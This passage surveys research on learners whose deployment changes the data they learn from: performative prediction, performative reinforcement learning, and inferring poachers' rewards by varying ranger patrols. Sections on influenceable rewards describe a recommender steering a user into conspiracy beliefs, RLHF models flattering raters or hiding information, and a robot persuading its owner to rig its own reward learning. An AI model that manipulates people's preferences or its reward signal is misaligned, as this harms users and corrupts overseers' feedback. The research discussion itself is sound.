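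Many real responses are not so smooth. Suppose doctors treat a patient if a model puts the risk of illness at 50% or more, and treated patients stay well while untreated ones fall ill. If the model forecasts illness, everyone stays well, so the retrained model forecasts health. Then everyone falls ill, and the forecasts alternate forever. A tiny change in the forecast around 50% reverses the outcome, so no finite ε describes the response. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" and point to cut-offs like this in medicine and education. Even without cut-offs, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard when responses are strong.

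Their solution is to choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. In the medical example, the learner could toss a coin between a forecast of 50% and one just below it. Half the patients then fall ill, and no fixed forecast fits those outcomes noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a learner with a convex loss and d parameters can always find a mixture within ε of stable after roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where ε is now the permitted error, however people respond. The number of deployments matters when releases are limited. Their example is a social media platform that may collect plenty of data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

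But a stable forecast isn't necessarily useful. If the model always forecast 50%, doctors would treat everyone and nobody would fall ill. The average squared error would be 0.25, almost exactly the same as under the coin toss, which leaves half the patients ill. A learner meant to keep patients healthy therefore needs a loss that penalizes illness.

### Retraining a policy

In sequential decisions, people's responses can also change which situations the learner meets later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to this case. Each policy π has its own reward function r_π and transition probabilities P_π. A policy is stable if no other policy would collect more reward under the r_π and P_π it brings about. It is optimal if it collects the most reward when every policy is evaluated under the reward function and transition probabilities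 that it brings about itself.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the learner chooses a with probability p, then a is worth 0.5 − εp and b is worth 0.5 + εp. A learner that always chooses b earns 0.5 per step and has no reason to change, because both actions are then worth the same. If it chose a with probability 1/4, it would earn 0.5 + ε/8. But b would then look better than a, and the next retraining would return the learner to always choosing b.

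Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d, the discounted time the learner spends taking each action in each state. The total reward is linear in d, so retraining can jump between extremes, as it does for the rangers. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖², which favours spreading time more evenly and provides the curvature that the convergence proof needs.

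The rangers can do the same by adding (λ/2) times the sum of the squared patrol shares to their loss. With λ = 5, retraining moves the share at the river from 50% to 61%, then 54%, then 59%, and it settles near 57%. The loss there is 1.22, lower than with the even split. With λ = 2, the penalty is too weak, and the share ends up alternating between 15% and 100%.

For the general problem, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

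λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) H⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and H is the horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor). With five states, a horizon of 10 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ would have to exceed 362,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total reward is at most 10. The penalty would then far outweigh the reward, and the learner would spread its time as evenly as it could, almost regardless of reward.

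The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller penalties worked in simulation. A principal steered an actor across a grid while followers decided whether to override each move. Each follower had a slightly different map of the hazards, and together they responded by a softmax rule. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the followers responded very sharply (inverse temperature 200). At an inverse temperature of 10, it converged only if λ was large enough. Noise in the followers' responses makes retraining easier, as it does inferring rewards.

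Both models assume that people finish adapting before the learner collects its next data. If the rangers moved every patrol to the river, the poachers might take weeks to notice. The loss would start at the predicted 0.76 and only later rise to 1.76, so the new patrol would look successful in an early evaluation. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. The paper assumes that the environment eventually settles if the policy stays the same, and it compares three ways of retraining.

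| Method | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Retrains after every round on that round's data |
| Delayed repeated retraining | Keeps a policy for several rounds, then retrains on the latest data |
| Mixed delayed repeated retraining | Also waits, but trains on data from several rounds |

Waiting reduces the λ needed for convergence when the environment depends only weakly on the policy, so the learner gives up less reward. Mixing data helps most when the environment changes slowly, because data from earlier rounds is still informative. In theory, the number of samples the mixed method needs per round can fall towards 1 − ε times the number delayed retraining needs, where ε measures how strongly each environment depends on the last. In the simulations of Rank and colleagues, the mixed method converged significantly faster than the others and found better policies. But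 all three methods are designed to find a stable policy, which may be far from the best one.

### Searching for the best policy instead

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an environment in which retraining makes no progress. It has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. The learner also receives a bonus of 0.5 times the entropy of its choices. It starts with the uniform policy, choosing each action with 25% probability.

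Under the uniform policy, every action earns 0.25 and leads to each state equally often, so no action is better than another. The entropy bonus also favours choosing all actions equally often, so retraining returns the uniform policy every time. With a discount factor of 0.95, this policy earns 5 in total, or about 18.9 with the bonus. A policy that always chose the same action would earn 1 per step, or 20 in total, even without the bonus.

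Chen and Huang's method evaluates each policy in the environment that policy creates. The learner takes its current policy π, picks a small random change u, and measures the total reward of π + u and π − u after the environment has responded to each. The difference shows whether changing the policy in that direction increases the reward. After averaging over many random changes, the learner moves the policy a small fraction of the way towards the action that looks best in each state, while keeping every probability above a fixed minimum. Retraining can't detect gains that come from the environment's response, because it compares all policies in the environment created by the current one.

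In the simulation, this method moved away from the uniform policy and reached a much better one. Chen and Huang also prove that the method finds a policy arbitrarily close to optimal if the responses are smooth, the learner visits every state often enough, and the regularisation outweighs the policy's effect on the environment.

That last condition fails in the paper's simulation, so the theorem doesn't explain the encouraging result. The proof requires a quantity μ to be zero or more, but in this environment regularisation adds at most 2 to μ, while the response of the rewards alone subtracts at least 80,000. By symmetry, small changes in any direction from the uniform policy also bring no first-order gain. The algorithm still leaves the uniform policy because its step size doesn't depend on the size of the estimated gain, so even a tiny apparent advantage is enough.

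The method also needs many trials. The simulation ran 401 iterations with 1,000 random changes each and evaluated two policies per change, for a total of about 800,000 policies. A program can do this in under two hours, but a platform that releases a few dozen models a year would need more than 10,000 years. A learner that can infer people's rewards may be able to predict how they would respond to most of these policies without testing them.

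### When deployment changes what people want

In the models described so far, any change in people's behaviour could be a new response by people with the same aims. If their aims change, an accurate forecast of their behaviour doesn't settle what the learner should try to achieve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case with *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. In the dynamic version, the person also has a *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one to another.

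In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown this content at −100, while influenced Bob rates it at +100. Suppose both rate doing nothing at 0. The scores over ten rounds, starting with natural Bob, are as follows.

| Whose preferences count | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
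|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's | −1,000 | 0 |
| Influenced Bob's | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 0 |

No policy is best for both versions of Bob, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. A recommender system that maximises engagement over time comes closest to using the preferences Bob has at each moment. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 in the first round, breaks even in the second, and gains from the third onwards, so the system will do it if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

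A system that learned natural Bob's preferences and kept to them would not try to change him. But if it had learned his preferences after he became a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way, and even steer him back if he lost interest on his own.

Retraining may not help, because once Bob has been influenced, he will sincerely confirm that he wants the content. Both policies are performatively stable. Each round of retraining will show that Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories if the system does nothing, and that he does if the system shows them to him. The data match the learned preferences perfectly in both cases, so they can't determine which policy is right.

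Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the system should maximise.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores everything they wanted before |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still influence the person |
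| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for the future | Weakens the system without preventing all influence |
| Privileged reward | Whichever the designers judge correct | Needs a contested judgement, and can still influence the person |
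| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must do at least as well as with no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward leads the system to influence Bob even if it acts only once, because he ends up approving of what it did. Carroll and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a response only after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

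Optimizing initial reward can also change people, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. If an assistant encourages him, he fully achieves this original ambition but hates being a poet.

A system that plans over a shorter horizon has less to gain from slow persuasion, but one that considers only the next step may still choose clickbait. A longer horizon would let the system account for the trust it loses by showing clickbait, but would also make influencing the user worthwhile.

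ParetoUD avoids harm by allowing only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no system. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Natural Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the system can't show him any. This could be the right answer for Bob, but the same rule would also prevent a tutor from teaching a pupil who dislikes the lessons at first and is later glad of them. The two cases can have the same rewards and transitions, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to tell education from manipulation.

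The finding that each notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious applies only to these eight. The examples are tiny and prove only that the failures can occur. The reward functions can't directly express a wish about one's own preferences, such as "I don't want to become someone who likes this". Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such wishes might help to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Their model also assumes that the designers know every reward function and how the system changes them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, since the choice between the two Bobs remains even with perfect knowledge. That is convincing about the choice itself, but it doesn't establish how often a choice as stark as Bob's arises in real systems.

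### Stopping a learner from steering what it learns

A system that learns its reward while trying to maximise it may have a reason to interfere with the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a system may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse under every reward it is considering.

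Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner cares about clean cups or clean plates. It will ask her later, and it assigns both answers equal probability. It scores only the items she names.

| Plan | Cups washed | Plates washed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash now, and let her answer freely | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Persuade her to say cups, then wash | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The robot prefers the second plan, although it washes fewer cups and fewer plates.

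Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to maximise. It is *uninfluenceable* if the learner finds out its reward only by learning facts about its environment. If the correct reward were what the owner already wanted, persuading her would change her answer but not the correct reward, so the robot would expect 4.5 from the second plan and choose the first.

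Every uninfluenceable process is provably unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. With only a few environments, the learner's influence on the result might happen to cancel out on average, leaving an influenceable process unriggable.

These conditions help when the learner is estimating a fixed fact, such as the owner's existing wish, but Bob's preferences depend on what the system shows him. Designers could set the target as whatever Bob wanted on the first day, so that the system would gain nothing by distorting its estimate. But this is the initial-reward notion again, with the same risk of locking in old preferences. An assistant that knew Derek's original ambition with certainty could still lead him to a life he hated. Armstrong and colleagues' conditions protect only the learner's estimate of its reward, so protecting the person would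 require further rules.

### What a learner can check

Performative prediction assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. A developer can test this by redeploying an old model and comparing the new data with the old. The assumption would fail for buyers who mislead the seller. For example, the strategic buyer who refused a price of 7 in the first period would accept it in the last, because her response depends on how the seller will use her answer as well as on the price. A price of 7 therefore doesn't produce a single distribution D(7).

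A limit on sensitivity is harder to confirm. A developer can prove that ε is at least a certain size by comparing two deployed models, but an untried pair might produce a much larger change. The bus company's records cover service levels between 0 and 1.33, so they don't show whether takings keep rising up to 2, the best choice if the straight line holds. Developers can sometimes rule out a smooth response without any data, for example if they know that doctors treat everyone above a certain risk score.

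The gradual models make a weaker assumption, but the learner still has to judge when people have finished adapting. If behaviour is steady for a month, people may have settled into their final response, or they may not have noticed the change yet.

Models of changing preferences require an estimate of what people would have come to want without the system. A platform could get one by withholding the system from a random group, although that group may still feel its effects through friends who use it. Comparing this group with users would show whether the system changed what people chose. To find out whether it also changed what they wanted, the platform would have to put both groups in the same situation and see whether they still chose differently.

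## Simulated tests of learners that vary their own strategy

When several rewards fit its data, a learner can change its own policy and see how the observed agents respond. The rangers did this when they tried a second patrol schedule and found that the poachers valued the river at 3 and the ridge at 2, rather than 10 and 9. A real park has far more than two areas, so it is less obvious which patrol to try next. Bergerault and colleagues proposed an algorithm that chooses the next patrol and tested it on simulated poachers.

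### Choosing the next patrol

In each round the leader commits to a policy, sees one action by the follower, updates its estimate of the follower's reward and picks a new policy. The algorithm assumes that the follower chooses actions by softmax with a known η, and that its reward has d unknown feature weights.

The learner estimates the weights by *maximum likelihood*. For any candidate weights, the softmax formula gives the probability of each recorded raid. The learner multiplies these probabilities and keeps the weights that make the product largest.

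To choose the next policy, the learner uses *Fisher information*, which measures how much one more observation should narrow down the weights. For a softmax follower it is

information(μ) = η² × covariance of ψ(b)

where ψ(b) is again the average features of the follower's action b under the leader's policy μ, and b varies as the current estimate predicts. A patrol tells the rangers little if the poachers are almost certain to respond in one particular way. It also tells them little if the possible responses don't differ in the features that are still in doubt.

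The learner adds up the information from all past rounds in a matrix G, with a small constant λ added along the diagonal so that G has an inverse. It then picks the policy with the highest score:

score(μ) = trace(G⁻¹ × information(μ))

Multiplying by G⁻¹ gives the most weight to whatever the learner knows least about. Suppose the rangers have recorded 100 raids under the even patrol and estimate the values at 3 and 2, with η = 1 and λ = 0.1.

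| Patrols at the river | Expected raids at the river | Score | Loss per raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.23 | 2.86 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.01 | 1.31 |
| 64% | 45% | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| 100% | 12% | 0.53 | 1.76 |

Another day of the even patrol would add almost no information, because it would only confirm that the river is worth 1 more than the ridge. The algorithm instead sends every patrol to the river. If the ridge is worth 2, about one raid in eight will still come to the river, but if it is worth 9, almost none will. After one day of this, the score for repeating it drops to about 0.35.

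The accuracy of these scores depends on the estimate used to compute them. If the rangers had started from an estimate of 10 and 9, they would have expected to learn nothing from guarding only the river, and the algorithm would have sent about 62% of patrols there. With true values of 3 and 2, that split is only a sixth as informative as the best one.

The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up, and the learner plans all the policies for it in advance. Treating the follower's choices as random, the learner calculates how often to play each action by itself so that the data cover every direction as well as possible. In the reserve, it puts all patrols at the river for half the warm-up and all of them at the ridge for the other half, much like the simplest method of Wu and colleagues.

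### How many raids it takes

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up and K further rounds, the Stackelberg sub-optimality of the resulting policy is, with high probability, at most of order d/√K. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. The proof uses the fact that an error in the estimated reward does harm only if it changes the predicted response to either the truly best policy or the one the learner adopts.

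No other algorithm can improve on the √K rate. The proof constructs a game in which one of the leader's d actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the learner has to find out which one. In the worst case, every algorithm has an average loss of at least √(d/K)/44 times the leader's largest payoff. With 32 features and 1,600 rounds, that is only 0.3% of the payoff, so the result is more useful for establishing the rate than as a practical limit. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d. Bergerault and colleagues state a bound on the average loss that would close this gap, but it doesn't obviously follow from the theorem they use to derive it.

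The warm-up is the expensive part. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about

ηS × exp(2ηS) × |B| × d²

rounds, where S limits the size of the weights and |B| is the number of follower actions. The exponential reflects how rarely a careful follower takes its worst actions. In the anti-poaching simulation below, ηS is at least 2.6, there are 23 targets and d is 3, which comes to about 98,000 raids. Doubling η would multiply that by roughly 360. Bergerault and colleagues used a warm-up of 50 raids or none at all, and found that it made little difference. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but it also means that the theorem does not explain their results.

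### Paying for exploration

The guarantee covers only the final policy, not what the leader loses while learning. In the reserve, the rangers lose 0.57 more per raid under the most informative patrol than under the best patrol.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, also choose the leader's actions by Fisher information, and one version of their method takes this cost into account. In round t the leader picks the action that minimises

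expected loss − ρₜ × information

with both terms calculated from the current estimate. The weight ρₜ shrinks towards zero, so the leader gradually stops exploring. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth and that, when both players' costs are quadratic, the leader's strategy converges to the best one. In their simulations of the quadratic case, exploring actively got the leader there faster.

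These results hold in the limit of infinitely many rounds, whereas Bergerault and colleagues bound the loss after a given number of rounds. Chen and colleagues also assume that any two values of the unknown parameters predict different responses to every leader action. This rules out the hikers and poachers, who behave identically under an even patrol. In the remaining games, the learner could eventually identify the parameters by repeating any single action, so choosing actions well only speeds this up.

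Their method needs that assumption because it scores each action while ignoring what the learner already knows. One of their scores, the trace of the Fisher information alone, would lead rangers in the reserve with an accurate estimate to send about 72% of patrols to the river every day, and no single patrol can determine both values. The G⁻¹ in the other algorithm prevents this by making a repeated patrol less attractive.

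### Simulated poachers in Lobéké

Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, taken from a benchmark of security games and based on recorded elephant movements. The model represents the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose among 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and a poacher who responds by the softmax rule chooses one of the 23 cells. Bergerault and colleagues gave each method up to 1,600 poacher actions and repeated the runs with 50 random seeds.

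| Method | Patrols that the poachers respond to |
|---|---|
| Active method | Chosen in each round for their information |
| Online random | A new random patrol in each round |
| Fixed random | One random patrol throughout |
| Fixed-expert maximum likelihood | The best patrol for the original task |
| Follower-only least squares | The rangers' patrol in a quantal response equilibrium |
| Zero-sum least squares | The same, and the learner also sees the rangers' actions |

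In the original task, the rangers' payoff was the negative of the poachers' reward. The experimenters then tested how well the learned rewards worked for rangers with other objectives. They generated 500 objectives by giving each cell a random priority, then kept ten that differed from one another as much as possible. The learner had to plan for these without seeing any more raids.

On the original task, the active method did about as well as fixed-expert maximum likelihood. Its advantage over the fixed-expert methods was clearer on the ten new objectives, where it also beat both kinds of random patrol. A likely reason is that the best patrol for the original task shows how poachers respond to similar patrols, which is all that task requires. New objectives require different patrols, and the active method collects data on how poachers respond to a wider range of them.

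The near tie on the original task is a better result for the active method than it looks, because collecting data under the best patrol means working out that patrol first, which normally requires knowing the poachers' reward.

But the learner's job was also easier than the rangers' would be. It already knew how much the poachers valued each cell and how much of the cell each schedule covered, so it had to estimate only three weights, on coverage, value and the product of the two. The true weights were 0, 1 and −2/3, so full coverage took away two thirds of a cell's value. In this game a single patrol provides 22 equations, which will usually determine three weights. The simulation therefore tests how efficiently the methods learn when a fixed patrol could eventually have been enough. It does not test whether they succeed in the case described by Lemma 2, where a fixed patrol is never enough.

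A second experiment made information much harder to find. The follower has two actions, and only the first of the leader's m actions affects their value to the follower. The leader gets 0.75 from any of its other actions. If it plays the first, it gets 1 when the follower picks its second action and 0 otherwise. With the true reward and η = 2, the follower then picks its second action 88% of the time, so the leader's first action is its best choice, earning 0.88 on average. A leader that doesn't learn this loses an average of 0.13 per round.

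A policy that mixes ten actions equally gives about a fortieth of the information that the first action gives on its own. The active method learned the reward quickly, but the two random methods did not, and they fell further behind as m grew. Bergerault and colleagues designed the game to produce this difference, so it shows how much a good choice of policy can matter, but not how often it will.

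Researchers tested whether learned rewards transfer before anyone used this kind of active method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, studied large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone else. They learned rewards in five simulated tasks, such as the spread of a virus, and then changed the rules for how an agent's situation develops. Under the new rules in the virus task, a policy based on their learned reward scored −1.71. The true reward gave −1.24, and two older methods gave −2.16 and −2.66.

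That test left out the hardest part of predicting how a population will adapt. The experimenters used the true reward to calculate how the population would behave under the new rules, and asked only how one agent should respond to that behavior. They also changed the environment themselves, so no learner acted on what it had inferred.

### Designing mazes for a partner

Varying a policy can also help a learner understand someone it wants to assist. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a machine and a person who share a reward that only the person knows. At the start of each episode, the machine commits to a policy and the person responds to it. If the machine's job is to unlock doors, for example, its policy determines the maze the person walks through. The person's route through one maze may fit many possible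 destinations, but their route through a different maze can rule some of those out.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the machine can create any environment, there is one in which the person's optimal policy reveals the reward except for its scale and a constant. That environment depends on the unknown reward, so the machine can't start with it, but it can check in a single episode whether any guess is right. The researchers call the assumption that the machine can create any environment very strong, since few machines have that much control over the world.

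Their practical algorithm doesn't calculate information at all. It picks a random reward that is consistent with everything the person has done so far, plays the policy that would be best under it and observes the response. If the guess was wrong, the person may do something that would make no sense under it, which rules it out. The machine's average loss shrinks to zero if three conditions hold:

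- The person always responds optimally.
- They break ties at random.
- Every guess that leads to a bad joint policy also predicts a response that the person might not give.

The last condition serves the same purpose as deliberate exploration in Bergerault and colleagues' work. It is not met for hikers and poachers under an even patrol, where no response can contradict either guess.

In the main experiment, the machine and a simulated person move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid with three hidden rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. At each step, the machine can open two of the four doors around the cart, and the person chooses which way to push. After a few episodes, the machine had a significantly lower loss per episode than a standard method that had seen the person's response to only one random policy. Randomly generated environments with 200 states gave similar results.

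The experimenters also tested a noisy person whose noise level the learner didn't know. In this test, the standard method received a new route in every episode, always in the same environment. Its estimate improved, but routes from new environments were much more informative. This is good evidence that a learner should vary its policy, but it can't show that choosing policies carefully is better than picking them at random, because the standard method never varied its policy.

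Noise also makes planning harder. When the partner responds optimally, some policy is best from every starting state. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when the partner is noisy. They use approximations because standard planning methods no longer apply.

### Watching an agent learn

All these methods treat each response as the agent's settled reaction to the current policy. Other work uses the agent's behavior before it settles. For example, a driver learning a new track brakes too late and drifts onto the grass, then corrects these mistakes. The corrections indicate what the driver is trying to achieve, including in situations that an expert would never get into.

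*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the observed agent's policy improves over time. Its methods build on a standard model of learning in which each new policy is a softmax of how valuable the actions were under the previous one. If an action becomes more likely from one policy to the next, the agent must have found it valuable, so successive policies carry information about the reward. In the experiments, an observer that optimised the recovered reward could do better than the agent it had watched, which isn't possible for a learner that only copies a beginner.

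*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) instead assumes that the agent adjusts the parameters of its policy in the direction that most increases its reward. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, drop that paper's restriction to rewards that are linear in known features. They study an agent that updates its parameters θ after each action by

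change in θ = α × γᵗ × reward × gradient of log π(action)

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. If an observer knows everything else in this equation, it can solve for the reward.

The observer doesn't see θ, so Sivakumar and colleagues group successive episodes into bundles, fit a policy to each bundle, and use the differences between these policies in place of the changes in θ. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more.

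The test used a seven-by-seven grid where the goal had a reward of 20 and other squares had penalties of 2 to 5. The agent learned over 5,000 episodes, in bundles of 15. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer began to recover the shape of the reward from just the first 750 episodes.

The assumptions are demanding, since the observer has to know how the agent learns and at what rate, and see every state and action. When the experimenters assumed the agent's neural network had 32 hidden units instead of its actual 16, the average fell to 46.9. The theory also provides little support for the experiment, because at the experiment's bundle size and discount factor, the error bound is uninformative unless the agent's policy changes by less than about 0.00002 per episode.

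Those conditions might hold for a program whose training method is public, but they are unlikely to hold for a poacher. The environment that the agents in this work learn about also stays the same. If the rangers changed their patrols while the poachers were still learning, the observer would have to separate the poachers' growing skill from their reaction to the change.

### Poachers who are slow or who lie

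The simulated poachers in Bergerault and colleagues' study respond immediately to each new patrol policy. Real poachers would have to watch patrols for some time to learn a policy's probabilities, and they could not do this if the learner changed its policy after every raid.

A delayed response can blur the data or, worse, mislead the learner. Suppose the rangers alternate between sending every patrol to the river and every patrol to the ridge, and the poachers always respond to the previous day's patrol. On days when the river is guarded, 95% of raids will be at the river, compared with 12% on days when the ridge is guarded. The learner will conclude that an unguarded raid is worth −2 at the river and −3 at the ridge, while a raid that meets a patrol is still worth 0. It will therefore wrongly infer that the poachers prefer guarded sites. The rangers could avoid this by keeping each patrol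 in place for longer, but they would then test fewer patrols in a season.

A more serious objection is that the simulated poachers always respond sincerely. They choose what suits them in the current round and ignore how the rangers will use what they learn from that choice. A poacher who foresees this has the same reason to mislead the rangers as the buyer who refused a price of 7. An active learner makes the deception easier to plan if the agent knows that a lasting decision will follow a test period.

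Suppose the rangers spend half of a test period guarding only the river and the other half guarding only the ridge. The poachers behave as if the river were worth 2 to them and the ridge 3, the reverse of the truth.

| | Sincere poachers | Lying poachers |
|---|---|---|
| Average take per raid during the test | 2.31 | 2.27 |
| Patrols at the river afterwards | 64% | 36% |
| Take per later raid, if they keep lying | – | 1.38 |
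| Take per later raid, if they stop lying | 1.19 | 1.64 |

Lying lowers the poachers' payoff by less than 0.04 per test raid. If the test lasts 50 raids and the poachers then do as they like, they recover the loss within four more raids. After a test of 1,600 raids, they would need about 130.

Rangers who kept checking their predictions could catch poachers who stopped lying, because their model would predict 55% of raids at the river and they would see 77%. But the poachers still get more by lying forever, 1.38 per raid instead of 1.19, and the record then fits the false reward perfectly. Choosing patrols with higher Fisher information doesn't help, because Fisher information measures what the learner would find out from a follower who answers honestly.

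A cooperative partner doesn't want to deceive the learner, but may still choose a suboptimal response to teach it, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example. The maze algorithm keeps only the rewards under which every response so far was optimal, so one such demonstration could permanently eliminate the true reward.

Simulations are well suited to measuring this kind of damage because the experimenter writes the follower's reward and can calculate exactly how much the leader loses, which nobody can do for real poachers. The same Lobéké model could include poachers who take a month to notice a new patrol, become more careful after an arrest, or imitate someone else's preferences. Running the model with each type of poacher would show which mistakes the algorithm tolerates and how much extra data it needs. To find out how common such poachers are, researchers have to observe people,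 preferably including some who know what a learner will do with their choices.

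## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to a learner

In laboratory experiments, people play the poacher, the factory manager or the music listener, replacing simulated agents that adapt exactly as programmed. The experimenter controls what participants know about the learner and what they can gain by influencing it.

### Poachers recruited online

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play poachers in a repeated Stackelberg game. In each round, a participant chose one of a park's 25 cells in which to set a snare for a hippopotamus. Nine rangers guarded one cell each. Participants could look up any cell's reward, penalty and probability of meeting a ranger, but not where the rangers would be.

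Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and about 38 played all five rounds, which took a little over two weeks. Participants earned $7.60 on average. Anyone who finished got $5 whatever they chose, so the choices were worth only about 50 cents a round.

Every group first faced a *maximin* patrol, the one with the best worst-case result for the rangers. Kar and colleagues then fitted a model to the group's attacks, calculated the best patrol against that model, and showed it to the same people in the next round. They tested each model on a different group and kept some groups on the maximin patrol throughout.

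An established softmax model scores each cell by a weighted sum of its coverage (the probability that a ranger guards it), reward and penalty. When fitted to first-round data, the model had a positive weight on coverage, 2.9 for one arrangement of the animals and 1.4 for another, and a slightly negative weight on reward. The poachers were avoiding the most heavily guarded cells, but these weights imply that they preferred cells with more coverage and fewer hippos. Kar and colleagues prove that the best patrol against a poacher who prefers coverage never varies, so a patrol planned with this model would always leave the same 16 cells unguarded.

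They suspected that the model misrepresented how people perceive probabilities, and replaced the coverage x with

f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

In one example, δ is 2.2 and γ is 2.4, so a poacher treats a 25% chance of meeting a ranger as 14% and a 50% chance as 69%. With this correction, the weight on coverage became negative, as it should be. But the earlier wrong sign may have had another cause. A maximin patrol guards the richest cells most heavily, so a learner can't easily separate the attraction of the animals from the effect of the rangers in first-round data.

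Even the corrected models did badly in the second round, the first in which the rangers acted on what they had learned. With most of the animals near the edges of the park, the rangers scored −5.26 using the corrected softmax model and −0.18 using the maximin patrol. The softmax model improved as participants faced a wider range of coverage levels, but with the animals in the centre, its total score passed the maximin patrol's only after all five rounds. Two more elaborate models, including the basis of a patrol-planning system called PAWS, still had lower totals than the maximin patrol at that point in both arrangements. Kar and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of variety in the data rather than too little of it, which agrees with what Bergerault and colleagues later proved about learning from a fixed patrol.

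Participants also reacted to their own luck. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. The map already showed the coverage, so they learned nothing new about the risk from succeeding. Part of the gap may arise because people who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may keep choosing such cells anyway. Comparing people who had attacked the same cell would remove this problem, because their results differ only by chance.

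Kar and colleagues built this reaction into a model called SHARP. It rates the attractiveness A of each kind of cell by averaging, over the rounds played, the following:

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

SHARP then multiplies the terms for animals and penalty by 1 + dA, and the terms for coverage and distance by 1 − dA. The factor d rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 before the last, so early results have less effect. In the paper's example, the score of a cell where every attack succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.86, which roughly triples the predicted odds of an attack there.

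SHARP beat every other model in every round after the first. A version with d fixed at 1 did better than the corrected softmax but worse than full SHARP, so modelling adaptation and distrusting early data both seem to have helped, though Kar and colleagues tested that version with only one arrangement of animals. SHARP's advantage over the maximin patrol, which involves no learning, could be small. In the second round with the animals near the edges, SHARP scored −0.10, only 0.08 better than maximin.

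The main weakness is that each combination of model and animal map had a single group of about 40 people, so some of the differences may come from who happened to be in each group.

### Hiding productivity from a planner

The ratchet effect gives people a much clearer reason to mislead a learner. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) studied it in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners at work. The theory predicts a *pooling equilibrium*, in which productive firms produce as little as unproductive ones, so the planner cannot use output to tell them apart. Play moved towards this equilibrium, but only gradually and incompletely.

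Multiplying the financial incentives by five significantly increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of neutrally, also increased it among participants who were managers, but had little effect on the students. Perhaps the managers applied their experience only when they recognised the situation. Play developed similarly in every version of the game.

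A learner can lose a lot even if only a few people hide what they know, so the honesty of some productive firms may not protect a planner. In the earlier example of the seller who first asks 7, suppose only some of the buyers with a value of 10 are strategic enough to refuse.

| Share of high-value buyers who refuse at 7 | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|
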